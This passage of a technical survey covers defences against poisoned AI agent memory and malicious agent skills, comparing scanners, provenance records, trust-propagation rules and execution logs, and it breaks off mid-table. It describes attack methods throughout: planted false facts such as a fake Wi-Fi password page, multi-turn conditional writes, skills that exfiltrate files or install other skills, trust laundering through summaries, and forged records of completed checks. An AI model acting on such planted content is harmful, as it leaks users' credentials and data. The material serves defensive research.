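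Attacks that span more than one turn of a conversation cause a similar problem. Google Cloud states that Model Armor inspects every prompt and response independently and keeps no conversation history. In the conditional attacks that Dash and colleagues tested, a document arrives in one turn and the agent writes to memory only after the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes", in the next. A scanner that inspects each turn independently can catch the document only when it arrives, because at the time of the write it receives only the user's reply.

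Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague studied this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated attacks, each a multi-step run of an agent with memory. The colleague describes the results in *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, published by Homeland Security News Wire. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the run. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could get past evaluations that judged each step separately, until the effects appeared in later interactions.

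The agents' behaviour also did not always get steadily worse. In the fuller version of the article that Stuff published, the researcher describes attacks that looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at another before they developed. An operator who looks into one odd step and finds the next few normal could easily stop investigating too early.

The researchers want security tests to follow an agent across a whole sequence of interactions. This seems right, but the article gives no detection rates and doesn't name the models, so an operator can't tell from it how much more a longer test would catch. *DriftGuard* goes further and argues that a detector should measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, instead of flagging suspicious content. The check then happens once the later context exists.

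### False facts with no suspicious wording

A scanner can also catch only what it was built to detect. Microsoft defines its main classes of document attack, such as fraud and information gathering, as types of commands. Meta uses a narrower definition, and its Prompt Guard 2 labels text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful.

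The line about the Wi-Fi gives no command and overrides nothing. A scanner that passes it is working as designed.

Google's filter for malicious addresses is a partial exception. It checks links in responses as well as prompts, so Model Armor could block the agent's answer before the user read it if the filter identified the false sign-in page as a phishing site. The filter probably wouldn't catch an address that the attacker had just registered.

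Dash and colleagues measured this weakness in four published defences against prompt injection. PIGuard and CommandSans use small language models, with 86 million and 279 million parameters respectively. DataFilter uses a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion. The researchers first ran each defence as published, then retrained or adapted all but DataFilter to counter memory poisoning.

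In the table, the detection rate is the share of poisoned inputs that the defence flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flagged. The next two columns give the detection rate separately for explicit attacks (commands, conditional commands and repeated claims) and plausible ones (false facts, invented records of past success and harmful steps in a new skill).

| Defence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Explicit attacks detected | Plausible attacks detected | Drop (points) |
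|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, as published | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 33 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 2 |
| CommandSans, as published | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 40 |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 29 |
| PromptArmor, as published | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 42 |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 32 |
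| DataFilter, as published | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 18 |

PromptArmor was the best of the four but still missed more than half of the plausible attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless text over twice as often as poisoned text, so an alert from it was evidence that the input was safe. The overall detection rates also depend on the mix of attacks. PromptArmor's overall rate of 67.67% reflects a mix of about three explicit attacks for every two plausible ones, and its rate drops to 42.50% against an attacker who uses only plausible facts.

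Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. The claim about retraining seems too strong. Retraining more than doubled PIGuard's detection of plausible attacks, and it cut CommandSans's false alarms from 45% to under 9% while raising its detection rate. But PromptArmor got slightly worse with adaptation, and no version of any defence caught even half of the plausible attacks. That shared limit is better evidence of a structural weakness than the overall averages are.

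The test did not include Prompt Shields, Model Armor or Prompt Guard 2, and PromptArmor's Llama 3.1 model is well behind current ones. A stronger model might detect more small clues, such as a sign-in address that doesn't belong to the company, but it still couldn't determine from the text alone whether this office asks its staff to re-enter their passwords.

### Most alerts are false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. But hostile text is rare, so even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Assume that one input in 1,000 is poisoned, and take PromptArmor's rates as published. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are poisoned, and the detector flags about 68 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, which is 999. So 68 of its 1,067 alerts are right, or about 6%:

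P(poisoned | alert) = (0.001 × 0.6767) / (0.001 × 0.6767 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.063

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the assumed rate of poisoning. If one input in 100 were poisoned, about 41% of alerts would be correct. If one in 10,000 were poisoned, less than 1% would be.

A higher detection rate hardly changes this. A detector with the 97.5% detection rate that Meta reports for jailbreaks, and the same 1% false-alarm rate, would be right in about 9% of its alerts. Reducing false alarms helps more. PIGuard as published finds only 38% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate is so low that about 10% of its alerts would be right. After retraining, it finds more attacks but raises so many more false alarms that under 1% of its alerts would be right. An operator who chose by detection rate alone would pick the retrained version and then probably stop reading the alerts.

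For a first deployment, Google Cloud suggests setting prompt injection detection to medium sensitivity and testing it on typical traffic. If false positives stay high, it suggests a stricter confidence threshold, which flags fewer harmless prompts but also lets more attacks through.

Scanning only what the agent proposes to save to memory also reduces the number of false alarms. Most of what an agent reads never becomes a memory entry, so there is much less to check. Each false alarm is also less disruptive, because it holds back one note for review instead of blocking a user's request.

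### Tools that scan the memory itself

Some tools do scan memory, while others scan skills, which may contain code and need different checks. Agent Memory Guard, an open-source OWASP project, sits between an agent and its memory store and screens every read and write. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), the guard's detectors look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected fields, and unusual sizes. The guard also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of values that should never change, which no longer matches if another program edits the value. This would help against direct tampering of the kind Cisco demonstrated, but only for content that the operator has declared fixed, and ordinary notes change all the time. A policy file determines whether the guard allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks what it finds.

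The project's benchmark has 55 cases, 40 of them attacks. The guard caught 37 of the attacks and raised no false alarms on the 15 harmless samples. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector expected, and the third was a large block of data just under the size limit. The median check took 59 microseconds, so checking every read adds little delay.

This is a decent result, but the test was very small. With zero false alarms on only 15 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The attacks fall into four categories that match the detectors: injection, tampering with protected fields, leaked data and abnormal size. None of them is a plausible false statement, so the guard's 92.5% can't be compared with PromptArmor's 67.67%.

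Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that the current rule-based detectors are a first layer. Since anyone can read the rules, the developers plan to test the guard against attackers who have read them. A later version is due to add anomaly detection based on machine learning.

ClawHub's *Memory Scan* describes a scanner that OpenClaw users can install to check the files their agent already has. It reads the long-term memory file, the daily notes and the configuration files for the agent's identity and the user's profile. It looks for harmful instructions, injection patterns, leaked credentials, commands to send data out, attempts to bypass safety rules or gain extra access, and unauthorised changes to the agent's personality. By default it matches patterns on the user's machine, but the user can also let a remote model analyse a redacted copy.

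The scanner runs on request or on a daily schedule. It quarantines a suspect line only with the user's approval, by backing up the file and blanking out the line. But an entry can influence every session between the write and the next scan, and with the default settings the scanner skips daily notes more than 30 days old. A dormant memory could therefore remain in those notes after the scanner has stopped checking them. ClawHub gives no detection rates.

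A proposal from the security company Forcepoint would do more to flag plausible false facts. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that each memory would carry a risk score, its source and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The score would rise if the wording was meant to shape future behaviour, or if a new web domain, contact or supplier suddenly appeared. The false Wi-Fi note contains no command, but it would score higher because it names a new domain. People deal with new websites and suppliers every week, so the value of the score would depend on how many honest notes it also flagged.

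Someone also has to examine what a scanner flags. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) surveyed common frameworks for agent memory, including mem0 and Letta, and found none that lets a person review a write before it enters long-term storage. Operators who want this review step have to build it themselves.

### Scanning memory as it loads

Scanning memory each time it enters the context would fix several of these problems. The scan would cover entries however they reached storage, including through direct edits to the files. It would check the version the agent will use, after any rewording or compaction, and could examine fragments together if they load together. An improved detector could also catch entries that an older one had missed.

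The scanner could also take the current request into account. The Canadian researcher gives the example of a note stating that requests from a certain person have already been approved. The note could be ordinary office information, but it deserves closer scrutiny if it is retrieved just as that person asks for a payment.

A false fact is no easier to recognise when it loads from memory, and may be harder, because the stored line has lost the web page around it and now looks like the agent's own note. Memory also normally contains instructions, such as a user's request to always use a particular package manager. A planted instruction can have the same form, so a detector that reacts to such wording will flag many legitimate preferences.

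False alarms also add up across a memory file. If a file holds 50 harmless entries and the scanner wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39% (assuming the errors are independent). Scanning an unchanged entry again with the same classifier usually gives the same result, so the harness should record which entries someone has cleared to avoid repeating the same false alarms at every scan.

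Dash and colleagues suggest checking stored entries against the agent's permissions instead of a catalogue of known attacks. The operator would specify what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which addresses it may contact. A list of the sites where staff may enter their passwords would be enough to reject the Wi-Fi note, however sensible it sounded. A note that a supplier has changed its bank details is harder to judge, because suppliers do change banks and the agent may well have permission to record it. The operator would want to know who supplied the new details, which a scan of the note can't reveal.

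## Checking installed skills

A skill is harder to check than a stored fact, because its purpose is to tell the agent what to do. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and many other agents now use the same format. People share skills through public marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users. Some agents also write their own.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

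A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format, this file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Most skills consist almost entirely of text. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found working instructions in 98.2% of them but scripts in only 14.6%.

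An agent loads a skill in three stages. When a session starts, the harness searches its skill folders and gives the model a list of names and descriptions, which takes up 50 to 100 tokens per skill. If a description fits the task, the model loads the full instructions, so a skill with a broad description is loaded for more tasks. The model then opens the skill's other files or runs its scripts as the instructions require.

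The harness usually searches the current project's folders as well as the user's own, so a skill can arrive inside a downloaded code repository without anyone choosing to install it. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* suggests loading project skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted. It also describes a common convention in which a project's skill replaces a user's skill of the same name, which would let an untrusted repository replace a skill the user had already checked. Claude Code uses a safer order, in which personal skills take precedence over a project's, and an organisation's skills take precedence over both.

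A skill's plain-language instructions have as much power as code, because the agent carries them out with its own permissions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step sends the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. This works even if the skill's folder contains no program, because the agent can write the necessary command itself.

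A scanner of user prompts normally doesn't receive a skill's text, just as it doesn't receive other stored memory, because the skill's description is already in the system prompt and the rest comes from disk. Even a scan of tool responses can miss the skill's instructions, because the harness can insert them directly when a user calls the skill by name.

Agent Skills also recommends letting the model read skill folders without asking the user each time, and protecting a skill's instructions from compaction. Both measures make skills, including harmful ones, work more reliably.

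### How skill scanners work

Skill scanners combine up to three methods. Signature checks compare the files with known malware. VirusTotal, for example, collects results from about seventy antivirus engines. Code analysis looks for dangerous commands and traces whether data from a sensitive file could reach the network. The third method uses a language model to judge whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose.

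Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) explains why the third method is necessary. A request for command-line access makes sense in a tool for deploying software but not in a recipe finder, and a list of forbidden words can't distinguish the two. The argument is sound, though Snyk has an interest in making it because it sells a scanner that uses a model. Snyk also found that one skill on ClawHub, presented as a scanner, was malware.

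ClawHub scans skills before listing them, and the marketplace Skills.sh shows results from three outside scanners. Yang, Ying and colleagues found no scanner on two other marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest. Users can run Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector themselves before installing a skill, or set them to run automatically whenever someone adds a skill to a shared project.

Yang, Ying and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,477 skills, 886 of them malicious. The table gives some of their results. Qwen3.6 is a small open model, and skill-vetter is a community-made skill that guides a coding agent through a review.

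| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked | Time per skill | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% | 0.05 s | none |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% | 4 s | none |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | 69 s | $0.0004 |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 48.0% | 17.3% | 1 s | none |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | 21 s | $0.16 |
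| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | 110 s | $0.55 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 78 s | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% | 70 s | $0.51 |

Adding a model to Cisco's rules made a large difference, but a more expensive model did not always help. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 cost over 400 times as much as Qwen3.6. It missed slightly fewer harmful skills but blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones. All these rates are probably better than a marketplace would get, because the researchers left out skills whose intent was unclear.

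When a scanner that uses a model missed a malicious skill, it had usually found the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it on review. This happened in 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the scanner. Access to credentials or local files was the most common source of false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key back to the service that had issued it.

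The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address both kinds of error. On a new set of 150 harmless and 150 malicious skills, the harmless skills that GPT-5.4 blocked fell from about 66 to 9, and the malicious ones it missed fell from about 11 to 6. Much of the weakness therefore comes from how the scanner uses the model, which the scanner's developers can fix with fairly little effort.

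Repeated scans of the same skill can also produce different verdicts. When the researchers ran the scanners three times with Qwen3.6 on one set of skills from real marketplaces, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector's changed for 57.4%. A single clean result from either scanner is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

Using several scanners covers more kinds of risk, but it also creates disagreements that someone has to resolve. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Only 0.69% of the skills got a flag from all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills got one from a single scanner. Among the 206 skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Among those labelled suspicious, SkillSpector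 had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. (A model assigned the final labels, partly from the scanners' own results, so these figures don't measure accuracy.)

Following every warning isn't practical, because SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the skills in ClawHub's published reports. Security checks may also miss malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that claimed to run such checks.

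In June 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that it had got deliberately harmful skills past the scanners of several marketplaces. It sent Cisco changes to strengthen Cisco's scanner. The scanner makers don't appear to have published replies. In a paper that month, Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, argued that no marketplace should rely on one scanner alone when choosing which skills to allow.

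### The audit of 31,132 skills

The most widely quoted figures on dangerous skills come from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a January 2026 audit by Liu, Wang and colleagues. They collected skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates and unsuitable files. They judged 26.1% vulnerable and 5.2% likely malicious.

A rule-based scanner and LLM-Guard, an open-source library of prompt scanners, first checked each skill. Any skill that either one flagged became a candidate, for a total of 12,847. LLM-Guard added only 1,144 that the rules had not flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the candidates, and a skill counted as vulnerable if the model confirmed a problem with a confidence of at least 0.6.

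"Vulnerable" covered deliberate malware, careless code and risky practices. About half of the flagged skills, or 12.8% of the total, had only minor problems, such as not specifying an exact version of a software package they depended on. On 200 skills that two researchers labelled by hand, 86.7% of the skills the process flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. The study's estimate of the true share of vulnerable skills is between 23% and 30%.

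The "likely malicious" label was based on the patterns found in a skill, not on a judgment about its author's intent. Liu and colleagues had assigned a severity to each of 14 patterns in advance, and they gave every skill the severity of its worst pattern. The highest level included hidden instructions and disguised code. It also included reading stored credentials and downloading a script to run, which many legitimate skills do. When the researchers manually reviewed the 87 skills with the highest risk, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

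*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a later study with a stricter standard, found a much lower rate. Of 98,380 skills, it confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or about 0.16%. Yang, Ying and colleagues reviewed those 157 again and agreed that 95 were malicious. Behavioural tests can miss a skill that stays harmless during the test, so 0.16% may be too low. But 5.2% is probably far too high for the marketplaces as a whole.

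The rate of malicious skills also varies a lot between marketplaces and over time. VentureBeat reports that Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, or about 1.9%. Koc and colleagues report that Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, during an attack campaign on ClawHub in early 2026.

The share of skills that are malicious affects how useful a scanner is. If it were 0.16%, only 2% of the skills blocked by skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would be malicious, compared with 67% if it were 12%.

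### What a check before installation can't reach

A scanner may not examine every file that ends up on the machine. According to VentureBeat, Gecko Security found that some installers copy a skill's whole folder into a software project, including files that the agent never uses but that other development tools may run automatically. The main scanners did not treat those files as a threat at the time. Limits on the agent wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't run the files. An organisation can reduce this risk with little effort by setting its other tools to ignore skill folders and rejecting skills that contain unnecessary files.

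A skill may also change after someone has checked it. Claude Code watches skill folders for edits, which is convenient for authors but means that a check at installation covers only the first version. In the GitHub histories that Huang, Cao and colleagues studied, 83.1% of successive edits came within a week of each other.

An update meant to improve a skill's security may not lower a scanner's risk rating. Huang, Cao and colleagues examined 876 such updates. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious findings after 15.2% of them, more after 12.5% and the same number after the rest. Either most of these updates fixed little, or the scanner couldn't detect what they fixed. A skill can also download instructions or code each time it runs, so its behaviour may change even when the files in its folder don't.

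Removing a skill does not undo what it has done. While it was installed, it may have led the agent to save a false memory, change a setting or add another skill. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes how a harmless-looking skill can direct an agent to download a malicious one. Deleting the first skill leaves the second in place. The removed skill's instructions may also remain in the current session, especially if the harness protects them from compaction. An operator who removes a suspect skill should end the session and compare the memory, settings and list of skills with copies from before the installation.

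### Skills that agents write and refine

A marketplace scanner never receives a skill that an agent writes for itself. Dash and colleagues found no check of a new skill's content before Hermes saved the file. Their attacks on this route, described earlier, often inserted a harmful step into a new skill.

Refining a skill could make such a step harder to remove. Suppose an agent learns to prepare a monthly report from a document whose instructions include sending a copy to an outside archive. The upload works, so the agent sees no error and treats the whole procedure as sound. In a later revision, it may add a step that waits for the archive's receipt and files it with the report. Deleting the upload will then break the skill, and the agent may well restore the upload to fix it.

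The problem is that the agent learns from whether a step ran, not whether it was authorised. A broad skill makes this worse because the agent uses it for more tasks and so gets more apparent confirmation. Dash and colleagues argue that repeated use strengthens a bad step, but they did not follow a skill through successive revisions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Operators can run an ordinary skill scanner on these files, but its accuracy on them is also uncertain. The seven datasets used by Yang, Ying and colleagues contained skills from public marketplaces and skills built by researchers. A harmful step in an agent's own skill may be harder to detect, because it sits inside a procedure that the agent has carried out successfully for a real user.

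### What the other controls cost

Pinning a skill means keeping one exact version until someone approves a new one. This prevents unnoticed updates to the files, but doesn't help if the first version was harmful or if the skill downloads new instructions when it runs. Someone also has to read each update, which delays useful fixes. For most skills this is a modest amount of work, since 58.5% of those in the GitHub study had fewer than five edits after creation. The 4% with more than twenty edits would take much more work, and most of these came with extra documents, scripts or project files that also need checking.

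A digital signature can show which publisher released a skill and that nobody has altered the files since. ClawHub planned to add signing but had not done so when Koc and colleagues described the system in June 2026. Knowing the publisher would help with bans, because attackers often reuse accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traced 703 malicious ClawHub skills to 50 accounts. But a banned publisher can open another account, and a known publisher can make mistakes. Koc and colleagues found poorly disclosed remote-control features in a skill from a trusted OpenClaw maintainer. Signing also requires publishers to protect their keys, and a rule that allows only established publishers would exclude useful work by new ones.

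Limited permissions are the most useful of these controls against a harmful skill that nobody has detected. If the harness prevents an agent from sending files to unknown addresses, a skill's instructions can't override that. The limits have to come from the harness, though. The skill format has an optional field called "allowed-tools", but Agent Skills defines it as a list of tools pre-approved for the skill, so a careless operator could end up giving a skill more freedom. Strict limits take time to set up and will break some legitimate skills. They also can't stop a skill from misusing access it needs. For example, an email skill could still send a message to the wrong person.

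Human review can take a skill's purpose into account, but it is slow. Liu and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that rate, reviewing 20 skills for a company would take 5 to 10 hours, and reviewing all 31,132 in the audit would take roughly 7,800 to 15,600 hours. Reviewers also disagree. In the study of attention-based detection, 121 of 359 flagged skills were still in dispute after independent reviews. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations keep their own small collection of approved skills and avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work. This seems right, and it keeps the amount of review manageable.

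Re-checking a skill when it loads catches changes that an earlier check missed. A full scan every time would be slow, since the scanners that use models took between about 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill. The harness can instead quickly compare a fingerprint of the whole folder with that of the approved version, and scan again only if they differ. It should also rescan unchanged skills after a major improvement to the scanner.

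Agents that refine their own skills will often change those skills' fingerprints. The operator can let the agent keep using the last approved version while a new one waits for review, though this slows learning. Reviewers should compare each revision with the original task as well as with the previous version, because a harmful step present from the start won't show up as a change.

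## Recording where each memory came from

An operator needs provenance to judge a note like the one about a supplier's new bank details. Provenance is a record of where a memory entry came from, who or what wrote it, and which earlier items went into it. The harness has to make this record when the agent saves the entry, because the original email or web page may be gone by the time anyone checks.

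### What the record holds

Six fields cover most of what an operator will want to know. The table shows their values for the false note about the office Wi-Fi.

| Field | Value for the Wi-Fi note | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The web page's address and a copy of its text | Identifies the outside party behind the claim |
| Writer | The agent, following its standing policy on useful facts | Separates the agent's own choices from the user's requests |
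| Time | When the agent saved the note | Shows which later sessions could have loaded it |
| Session | The conversation about the dropped connection | Leads to the full log of what the agent read and did |
| Parent entries | Any stored notes the agent drew on | Connects the note to others with the same origin |
| Granted authority | May inform an answer, may not supply a sign-in address | Limits what a tool call can take from the note |

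A memory's source is easy to confuse with its writer. The agent wrote the Wi-Fi note, but a stranger supplied its content. If the store records only the writer, the claim will look like the agent's own knowledge.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a memory defence that keeps a similar record. Each entry lists its writer, time, parents and a trust label. It also holds a hash, or fingerprint, of the original source and another of everything in the context at the time. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of a page matches what the agent read, but it can't recover a page that has been taken down, so it's worth keeping the copy as well.

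MemLineage gives each tool its own rules about which sources have authority over its actions. A payment tool, for example, may take the recipient from a trusted bill or a fresh request by the user, but not from a to-do item in outside material. Ouyang and Hou compared these rules with a cruder gate that refuses a sensitive action whenever any untrusted text is in the context. They tested both on 13 scripted actions that a user had legitimately requested, with trusted and untrusted material mixed together. The cruder gate refused all 13, while the per-tool rules blocked every value the attacker had supplied and still completed nine, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source.

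### How a summary hides a web page

Suppose the user tells the agent that the Wi-Fi drops every afternoon, and the agent also reads the false help page. It stores both statements and later merges them to save space. The table gives each entry a trust value between 0 and 1 (invented for this example).

| Entry | Content | Writer | Parents | Trust from the writer alone | Trust passed on from parents |
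|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Wi-Fi drops every afternoon | User | none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | Staff re-enter their password at an outside address to reconnect | Web page | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | The Wi-Fi drops every afternoon, and staff re-enter their password at that address | Agent | A, B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | Advised the user to sign in again at that address | Agent | C | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the lineage graph, arrows run from A and B to C, and from C to D. The graph has no loops because an entry can only derive from earlier ones.

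If the harness sets trust by the writer alone, the page's claim goes from 0.2 to 0.8 as soon as the agent merges it with something the user said. Nothing in the record is false, since the agent really did write the summary. This is known as laundering. To prevent it, the harness has to give a derived entry *c* the lowest trust found among its writer and its parents *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

T(*c*) = min(T(writer), T(*p*₁), …, T(*p*ₙ))

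Under this rule, the user's true statement about the afternoons also drops to 0.2 once it is part of C. Keeping A in memory, or summarising trusted and untrusted entries separately, would avoid this but take up some more space.

### The lower of two trust scores

A system could also judge an entry by how reliable its wording sounds. This is useful for honest sources, because people tend to hedge when they're unsure. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a component that scores a statement's reliability from phrases such as "I think" or "confirmed". It helped a memory system choose between conflicting statements.

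But an attacker chooses the wording. When Singh phrased a false claim about a company's database confidently, as something already verified, the component gave it an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions. Singh wrote both the false claims and the scorer, so the result shows that such a signal can be gamed, but not that a particular product would fail. Still, it is consistent with the tests by Sunil and colleagues, in which poisoned entries received perfect scores.

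The remedy is to let content lower an entry's trust but never raise it above what its source deserves:

trust = min(provenance trust, content trust)

Under this rule, sounding confident does not make a stranger trusted, but a hesitant remark from the user counts for less than a firm one. Singh tested the rule in a simulation, with 400 trials for each combination. Four trusted reports first established a true value, then an attacker sent false reports through a channel with a provenance trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the memory ended up with the false value.

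| How the memory chooses | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest report wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust from content alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower of provenance and content trust | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fifty reports do no better than one because the system treats a report's trust *r* as the probability that the report is right. With two possible values, each report of the false value multiplies that value's odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). When *r* is 0.2, that factor is a quarter, so each repetition makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 the factor is 1 and repetition changes nothing. Above 0.5, enough reports will make the system favour the false value. In the simulation, the defence held against any number of reports when channel trust was 0.5 or lower, and failed above about 0.55.

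Taken literally, the arithmetic makes a report from a source trusted at 0.2 count as evidence against whatever it claims. An attacker using such a source could therefore weaken a true belief by repeating it, if the memory already held a rival value. Ignoring these reports would probably be safer than counting them as evidence against their claims.

The rule also holds back accurate corrections. When Singh sent true updates through a channel trusted at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the memory also held many conflicting reports. Users would find that the assistant fails to learn from a correct web page. Someone also has to assign the trust levels, which Singh took as given in the simulation.

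When the false report came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's material, and the report took on the tool's high trust, attack success went back to 100%. It returned to zero only when the report kept the low trust of its original source. Singh supplied that lower value by hand and left open how a working system would determine it. The merged summary has the same problem, which MemLineage is meant to solve.

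### Passing labels along the graph

MemLineage gives each entry one of four labels: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external. A higher label is worse, so the rule takes a maximum where the earlier formula took a minimum. Each arrow from a parent *p* to a new entry *c* also has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new text. Only parents above a threshold τ count:

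label(*c*) = max { label(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

An external label therefore persists through any number of rewrites, as long as every arrow along the way is above the threshold. Before a sensitive action such as sending email or moving money, a gate checks the labels on the memories that influenced the action and can block it. The agent can still use an untrusted memory to answer an ordinary question.

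Finding the weights is the hard part. The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to every memory the agent retrieved before writing the new entry. A more selective method uses another language model to estimate each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou also describe reading the weights from the model's attention, an internal measure of which words it is using, but this requires access to the model's internals, and they left testing it for later.

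Most of the MemLineage tests use fixed scripts, where each attack either works or doesn't. Another test ran a two-session attack on live models, in which the agent summarised an outside vendor document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex attempted the attacker's action in 25% of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10. With MemLineage, neither carried it out, though with so few trials the true rates could still be as high as 16% and 28% respectively. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action, so its trials don't show whether MemLineage helps.

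In a separate banking test, the researchers set the agent up to treat tool output as instructions, and it made the attacker's payment in all six cases. MemLineage stopped all six. However, the gate's labels for which payment details to trust came from the benchmark's answer key. A real product would need its bank or invoicing connections to supply such labels, which would take a lot of integration work.

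### What a signature proves

Provenance records are only useful if an attacker can't rewrite them. MemLineage therefore signs every entry. The writer computes a signature from the entry's exact contents and a secret key, and the harness checks it with a matching public key. The signature covers the trust label and the list of parents as well as the text, so changing "external" to "trusted" makes the check fail. A complete write, including signing, took about 0.2 milliseconds and a check about 0.08, far less time than a call to a language model takes.

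A valid signature proves that someone with an authorised writer's key produced the entry and that nobody has altered it since. Checking signatures would catch a direct edit like the one Cisco demonstrated on Claude Code's memory files, provided the malicious installer couldn't read the key. It might be able to, because it ran with the user's permissions and many programs keep their keys in files that the user can read.

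The signature doesn't show that the entry is true, or that its writer relied on good sources. An agent that believes the false Wi-Fi page will sign the note as it would any other. When Ouyang and Hou tested signatures without a lineage graph in their scripted attacks, the signatures stopped entries from an unknown writer, but not a laundered summary or poisoned entries that the agent had signed itself. In the two-session attack, the signed summary appeared as trusted, with no parents.

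### Checking claims about the agent's own work

An authorised writer may also be under an attacker's control. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies a compromised plugin that has permission to write to memory. The plugin adds false records of the agent's own reasoning, such as a note that the agent has already validated the source of a medical record. The note contains no command and has a valid signature. The agent mistakes it for its own history and skips the check.

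Their defence, PoEM, ignores the wording of the note and looks up whether the step actually ran. The code that carries out the agent's actions keeps a separate log, and only that code can write to it. Each log record has a tag computed with a secret key *k* from the action *a*, its subject *x*, the step number *s* and the previous record's tag:

*m*ᵢ = HMAC*ₖ*(*a*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a tag that nobody can produce without the key. Since each tag depends on the one before, changing an old record breaks the chain. When the agent proposes to skip a safety step, PoEM checks the chain and looks for a record of that step for the same subject. If it finds none, the agent must carry out the step.

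Rahman and Kim tested three tasks: adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table shows how often forged notes worked after the attacker reworded them to sound ordinary, with 300 trials for each model and defence. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a step that had actually run.

| Defence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips kept |
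|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
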